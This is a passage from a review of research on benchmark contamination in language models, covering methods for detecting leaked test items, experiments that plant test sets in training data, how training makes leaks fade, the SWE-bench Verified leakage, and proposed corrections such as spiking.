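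*BenchMarker* (2026) compares exact lookup with a method closer to that of Li and colleagues, in which a language model judges whether web search results contain the test question. Exact lookup agreed significantly less well with a validation set of multiple-choice questions. However, the comparison tests how well each method detects that a question is online, and a question can be online but absent from the corpora that exact lookup searched. Some of the apparent misses by exact lookup may therefore be correct.

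### Which rule best predicts a higher score

Because the many rules for detecting contamination give different rates, Singh and colleagues proposed judging a rule by whether models do better on the items it flags. Their Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM) uses the estimated performance gain, which is a model's overall score minus its score on the items the rule doesn't flag.

They compared four rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from the Llama 1 family and three from the Pythia family. Each rule gives every item a contamination score from 0 to 1, and a threshold then divides the benchmark into clean and dirty items. For each model and benchmark, they chose the threshold with the highest value of

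z = estimated performance gain ÷ (σ ÷ √N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores across the benchmark's items and N is the number of clean items. A large z means that the gain is unlikely to be chance. The formula also penalises a threshold that leaves few clean items, because a small N makes the divisor larger.

Three of the rules add up all the matching parts of an item, wherever in the corpus they occur. The fourth, which Singh and colleagues devised, counts only the longest single match. Suppose four separate eight-token runs from a 40-token item occur on four unrelated pages. Adding them up gives 32 ÷ 40, or 0.8, although no page contains anything like the item. The longest match gives 8 ÷ 40, or 0.2. If a single page contained a run of 32 tokens, both methods would give 0.8. The longest match therefore separates a real copy from a collection of common phrases. This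 helps most with school mathematics, where stock wording such as "to make every square inch of the" recurs in unrelated problems.

The longest-match rule detected a significant gain for 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other rules. It was the only rule to detect a significant gain on GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) or MBPP (short programming tasks). It did worse on HellaSwag and, to some extent, on PIQA. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because they graded both by comparing the probability the model assigns to each possible ending, so even stray fragments of the correct ending can help.

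Infini-gram mini's score has the same weakness as the rules that add up matches, because its 50-character substrings can come from different pages. The high 80% threshold and the length of the substrings seem to limit this problem, given the low rate of false alarms.

Singh and colleagues also found that requiring matches longer than eight tokens made the rules miss items that models did better on. On PIQA, one of the rules matched 67.9% of items with eight-token runs but only 33.8% with ten-token runs, and the largest Llama model did better on many of the items that only the eight-token runs matched. Ignoring text that occurs only once in the corpus had a similar effect.

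Singh and colleagues argue that developers have reported such small effects because their rules for detecting leaked items were poorly chosen. A rule that is too strict leaves leaked items in the clean group, which raises the clean score. A rule that counts scattered fragments puts ordinary items in the dirty group, which dilutes any advantage that group has. Both errors make the groups more alike and shrink the estimated gain. With their preferred settings, Singh and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 1 model gained 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They estimate gains of at least 10 points on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA.

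These estimates probably overstate the effect of leaks. Singh and colleagues chose the rules and thresholds that produced the clearest gains, and a rule can produce a gain by flagging easy items, as may have happened with GPT-3 on PIQA. They acknowledge this danger and describe their results as correlational. Their method also can't show that a leak was harmless, because it treats any flagged item that brings no gain as a false alarm. But their mechanism is convincing, and a developer's finding of no effect is weak evidence if its rule sorted the items badly.

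### Semantic duplicates

All these rules compare wording, so they miss a question that someone has rewritten completely. For example, a page might contain the question "A cistern holds 320 gallons and loses 8 gallons every minute. When will only 80 gallons be left?" The container and numbers differ from those in the tank question, but the method and the answer, 30 minutes, are the same. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) calls a text a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This is broader than a paraphrase because it includes more general problems that need the same method.

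They looked for duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the same family as the OLMo models that Godey and colleagues examined. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining corpus and all of the post-training data, which developers use later to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieved the training texts closest to each test item. They then used a language model to classify whether each retrieved text was a duplicate of the test item.

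They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. These figures are lower bounds because the search covered only a small part of the pretraining corpus and the judge missed some duplicates in a check against human labels. Ordinary decontamination would have removed very few of the duplicates. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and GPT-3's 13-gram rule caught 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates.

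The 100% figure for MBPP is less serious than it sounds. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the duplicate that Spiesberger and colleagues print is just another program that does so. Any large collection of code will contain solutions to such a routine task. The CodeForces result is more informative because competition problems are less ordinary, though the easier ones were more likely to have duplicates. Neither figure is a rate for Common Crawl, since much of the data the researchers searched was post-training data.

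They also found that Olmo 3's post-training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, even though Olmo 3's developers had decontaminated the data. The developers have since corrected this.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how duplicates affect scores by training Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then testing it on both halves. Before this training, it scored 66.0% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, and 46.4% on MBPP. The table gives its scores after the training. For MuSR, it shows the best result from three kinds of semantic duplicate.

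| Extra training on | MuSR, duplicated half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, duplicated half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved just as much on items it had seen no version of, so it can't have been recalling answers. Training on texts that were merely similar to the test items brought little or no improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues call the pattern shallow generalisation: a model gets better at the kind of problem in one benchmark without getting better at related benchmarks. The training examples also included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, from which Olmo 3 may have learned how to approach MuSR's stories.

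The evidence that the improvement is limited to the benchmark itself is weaker. For MuSR, the related benchmark was a set of detective puzzles. Olmo 3 scored 28% on them, barely above the 24% expected from guessing, so they may have been too hard to show any progress. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the model's score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a broader gain in programming skill. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one version lowered the score by more than eight points.

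Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a proportion of duplicates closer to what they had found in real data. They trained three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were semantic duplicates of MuSR items, four for each item in one half of the benchmark. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

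The duplication rate is less realistic than it sounds. Spiesberger and colleagues took the rate they found for MBPP, four duplicates per 10,000 examples, and applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates. Because they duplicated 125 items at that rate simultaneously, one training example in twenty was a MuSR-style story. A pretraining corpus would be far more varied, and a model would usually train on each text fewer than ten times.

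## How far leaked questions raise scores, and what scores still show

Godey and colleagues compared dirty and clean scores on MMLU, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. They split the questions by whether they occur in OLMo 2's training data and tested ten models on both groups. All ten scored higher on the questions in OLMo 2's data, by 3.8 to 8.5 points, and OLMo 2's advantage of 6.2 points was about average. The other models may have trained on the same questions, or the questions may just be easy. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to plant test items in training data themselves.

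### Planting test items on purpose

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. MATH is a set of 5,000 competition problems for which a model has to write out a solution. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum.

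The gain came entirely from recall. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones, which solved almost none. But models this small can't do competition mathematics at all, so they had little skill for the exposure to improve. Spiesberger and colleagues used the far more capable Olmo 3 and did see gains on problems it had not trained on.

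A hundred copies of the test set would also make it a far larger share of the training text than it is in any crawl. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so a hundred copies would make up 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest model's.

Smaller amounts of contamination also had a measurable effect. Schaeffer and colleagues measured loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the reference solutions. From the clean models, they extrapolated the lowest loss that any amount of computing could reach without contamination. Almost all the models trained on even one copy of the test set had a lower loss than that, though the exact limit is uncertain because the extrapolation rests on five small model sizes. A model that predicts a solution slightly better may still be unable to recite it, since one wrong token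 can lead to more errors. When the researchers made the models choose their words more randomly, scores at high contamination fell by a factor of up to 40.

Multiple-choice tests are much easier to inflate. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, in the training data and held out 10,000 others for comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

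| Parameters | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Twelve copies of a multiple-choice test added 25 points to the score of a 350-million-parameter model, while ten copies of MATH added almost nothing for a model of nearly the same size. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others.

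### Why further training can erase a leak

Twenty training tokens per parameter is roughly compute-optimal, meaning it gives the best model for a fixed amount of computing. Developers now often use many more tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B, for example, had over ten times as many.

Bordt and colleagues found that this extra text can make a leak's effect undetectable. In their smallest model, 12 copies of each leaked question raised scores by 18 points at twice the compute-optimal amount of data, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that amount. They also planted questions early in a run and then continued with clean text. After further training on five times the compute-optimal amount of data, even questions planted 144 times gave no detectable advantage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which shares an author with that study, also found strong forgetting, but 144 copies still had a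 significant effect at the end of training. The paper tentatively attributes this remaining effect to differences between the groups of questions.

Further training also reduces the effect of leaked questions in larger models. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of each of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised its scores by an average of 17 points. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, but HellaSwag and PIQA scores were still about 2 points too high.

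Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. The direct contribution of an earlier step fades accordingly:

share remaining = (1 − learning rate × weight decay), multiplied together over all later steps

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each training step keeps 99.997% of what earlier updates added to the weights, so about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Models in the experiments forgot faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues use it as a cautious estimate for models that are too expensive to experiment on. By this estimate, OLMo-7B forgot the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B forgot the data from the first 10%.

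The effect of a leak can therefore easily last, especially if the leak comes late in training. Godey and colleagues, for example, increased the share of higher-quality text as training went on. With some quality filters, this would also increase the share of test items. Forgetting also depends on new text. When Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, part of the leak's effect remained. Questions spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than those concentrated at the beginning or the end, and copies scattered across dozens of crawls would probably be spread this way.

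The MATH experiments also showed that fresh text dilutes contamination. As the researchers added more of it, up to 16 times the compute-optimal amount, clean models got better at predicting the test solutions while heavily contaminated ones got worse. In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain how a leak can have a large effect in one experiment and a negligible effect in another. They argue that memorisation depends on a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test reduces its training loss). They measure the dose as the benchmark's share of all training tokens, so the same 12 copies become a tenth of the dose if a developer adds fresh text until the corpus is ten times as large.

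The number of copies therefore means little unless we also know the size of the corpus and the model. A larger corpus is not a reliable safeguard either. Bordt and colleagues held the number of copies fixed while they added clean text, but a developer who adds more crawls will probably also add more copies of the test.

Results from a larger model show that model size also affects how far leaked questions raise scores. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, about three times the compute-optimal amount. Only one model in each pair had test questions planted in its training data. The paper's figures imply that one copy of the planted MMLU questions raised accuracy on them by at most about six points, 16 copies by roughly 20, and 64 or more by over 40.

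### Training on the tests at the end

The effect of a leak late in training has less time to fade. Divyansh Singh's *LeakScale* (2026) tested such leaks with new tasks whose answers depended on private information, so a model could not work them out. Singh trained pairs of adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a finished model, and showed each group of tasks to only one adapter in the pair. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points.

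Godey and colleagues went much further and deliberately trained one version of their model, Gaperon-Garlic, on benchmark test sets in its last stage of training. The table compares its MMLU scores with those of Gaperon-Pepper, which had the same amount of training without the test sets. Each question followed five worked examples.

| Model size | Pepper | Garlic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 52.0 | 64.9 | 12.8 |
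| 24 billion parameters | 52.2 | 79.8 | 27.5 |

Even then, the models did not fully memorise the tests. Godey and colleagues had to make test data 16% of the 8B model's final training mix to match the average score of Qwen-2-7B, a model of similar size. They suggest that the ordinary text in the mix kept the model from overfitting. When they raised the share of test data above 75%, the model did memorise the tests, and its scores collapsed if the test prompt differed even slightly from the training format.

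They also tested the 8B model on four benchmarks left out of the training data. Its score on CareQA, a healthcare test, rose from 39.4% to between 54.8% and 56.3%, depending on the share of test data in the mix. Its scores on the other three moved by less than four points. Practice on MMLU may have helped with CareQA, since MMLU includes medical subjects and uses multiple-choice questions, but the experiment does not isolate the reason.

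A common check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. The CareQA result complicates this check, because training on leaked tests can also raise the score on new questions, which makes the drop small. The new score may still fairly measure what the model can do, but a small drop doesn't show that the training data was clean.

Rewording the original questions has a different weakness, which is that it can miss models trained on paraphrases of the test. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes a check that measures the gap between a model's scores on original and paraphrased questions, corrected for the gap that a clean model shows. The corrected gap averaged 0.187 for models trained on the test set and was close to zero for models trained only on the benchmark's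 official training questions. It was −0.091 for models trained on a paraphrased test set, so the check missed that leak. The paper also concludes that contamination seldom changes the order of models on a leaderboard, which suggests that rankings are more trustworthy than scores.

### Judging current models

SWE-bench Verified shows how leakage and a badly built test can distort the same score. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a real problem in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

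One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the flawed tasks had tests that required details the task never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If passing them requires inside knowledge, a model without it could not score much above 84%.

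OpenAI's other reason was leakage. It used GPT-5 to test what three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task description. Leakage also made the faulty tests easier to pass, since a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one it recalled when the developers had introduced an option that the hidden tests required. OpenAI did not estimate how many points leakage added overall.

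It linked the leak to the open-source repositories that the tasks came from, which many developers use for training, but did not trace it to Common Crawl. Xu and colleagues found SWE-bench text in crawl data, but developers also collect code directly from its source, so the models could have learned the fixes without crawl data.

Keeping test questions private may not keep a benchmark useful for long. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer tell the best models apart. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. They calculated

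saturation index = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. An index near 1 means that the leading models are indistinguishable.

This is weak evidence about leakage, because only four of the benchmarks were private. The index also measures how saturated a benchmark is now, not how quickly it became saturated. It depends heavily on how the researchers calculate uncertainty, since they treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100 to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the top scores on such a test were 90% and 88%, the index would be about 0.8, which counts as high. With the true number of questions, it would be almost zero. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat saturation as a sign of leaks. Leading models may also have similar scores because they have mastered the task, or because their developers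 have all worked towards the same kind of test.

Some results can't come from leaked answers because the problems were unsolved. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model could draw on published mathematics, but no web page contained the solution. This is strong evidence that the model can do more than recall, although it doesn't show how much of any model's benchmark score comes from recall.

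### Remedies

The simplest remedy is for developers to report how much of each test was in their training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined the leading models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found adequate information for only nine. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an overlap analysis. Overlap figures are most useful when developers also report how they matched test items to training data and how the model scored on items with no match.

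Private tests stay off the web, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs them. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a developer may store the questions people send to its model during testing and train on them later. Newly written tests are clean at first, but later models can train on them. Replacing the questions regularly is expensive and makes scores harder to compare over time.

In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not train on. When a model reads a question, it computes internal values and uses them to write the answer. Benchmark makers would release some of these values instead of the question's words. A model can use them to answer, but ordinary training needs the words.

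Each model has its own internal values, so evaluators would have to translate them from one model to another, and translation errors could change the score. The scheme also fails if someone can reconstruct the questions. People couldn't read most of the questions, so faulty ones like those in SWE-bench Verified would be harder to find.

Wei and colleagues would instead accept that some leakage will happen and correct the score afterwards. Their method, spiking, works as follows:

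1. Before training, the developer plants some randomly chosen test questions at known rates and holds others back.
2. After training, the developer measures how predictable the model finds the text of each question. Memorised text contains few surprises.
3. The planted and held-back questions show how to convert this measurement into a probability, p, that any given question was in the training data.
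4. For each question, the developer also estimates c, the chance that the model would have answered correctly without a leak. Wei and colleagues base this on another language model's confidence in the right answer.

The corrected score is the average, over all questions, of

p × c + (1 − p) × y

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Suppose a model gets the tank question right, with p = 0.9 and c = 0.3. The answer then counts as 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.37 of a point. If p were only 0.1, it would count as 0.93.

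Wei and colleagues tested this on simulated MMLU tests in which 30% of the questions had leaked. The table shows the typical error in the score, in percentage points.

| Leaked questions | Copies of each | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random | 16 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones | 64 or 256 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
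| Medium ones | 64 or 256 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| Hard ones | 64 or 256 | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works well for heavy, random leaks. When the leaked questions are easy, it makes the score much less accurate, because it lowers the score for questions the model would mostly have answered correctly anyway. Real leaks may well contain more of certain kinds of question, and a developer would not necessarily know which.

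Spiking needed only ten planted questions to calibrate p, although estimating c took several hundred clean ones. The simulation covered only exact copies, so it is unclear whether the method would work for paraphrases or semantic duplicates, whose wording may not register as familiar. The developer also has to plant the questions before training, so spiking cannot correct the scores of a model trained without them.
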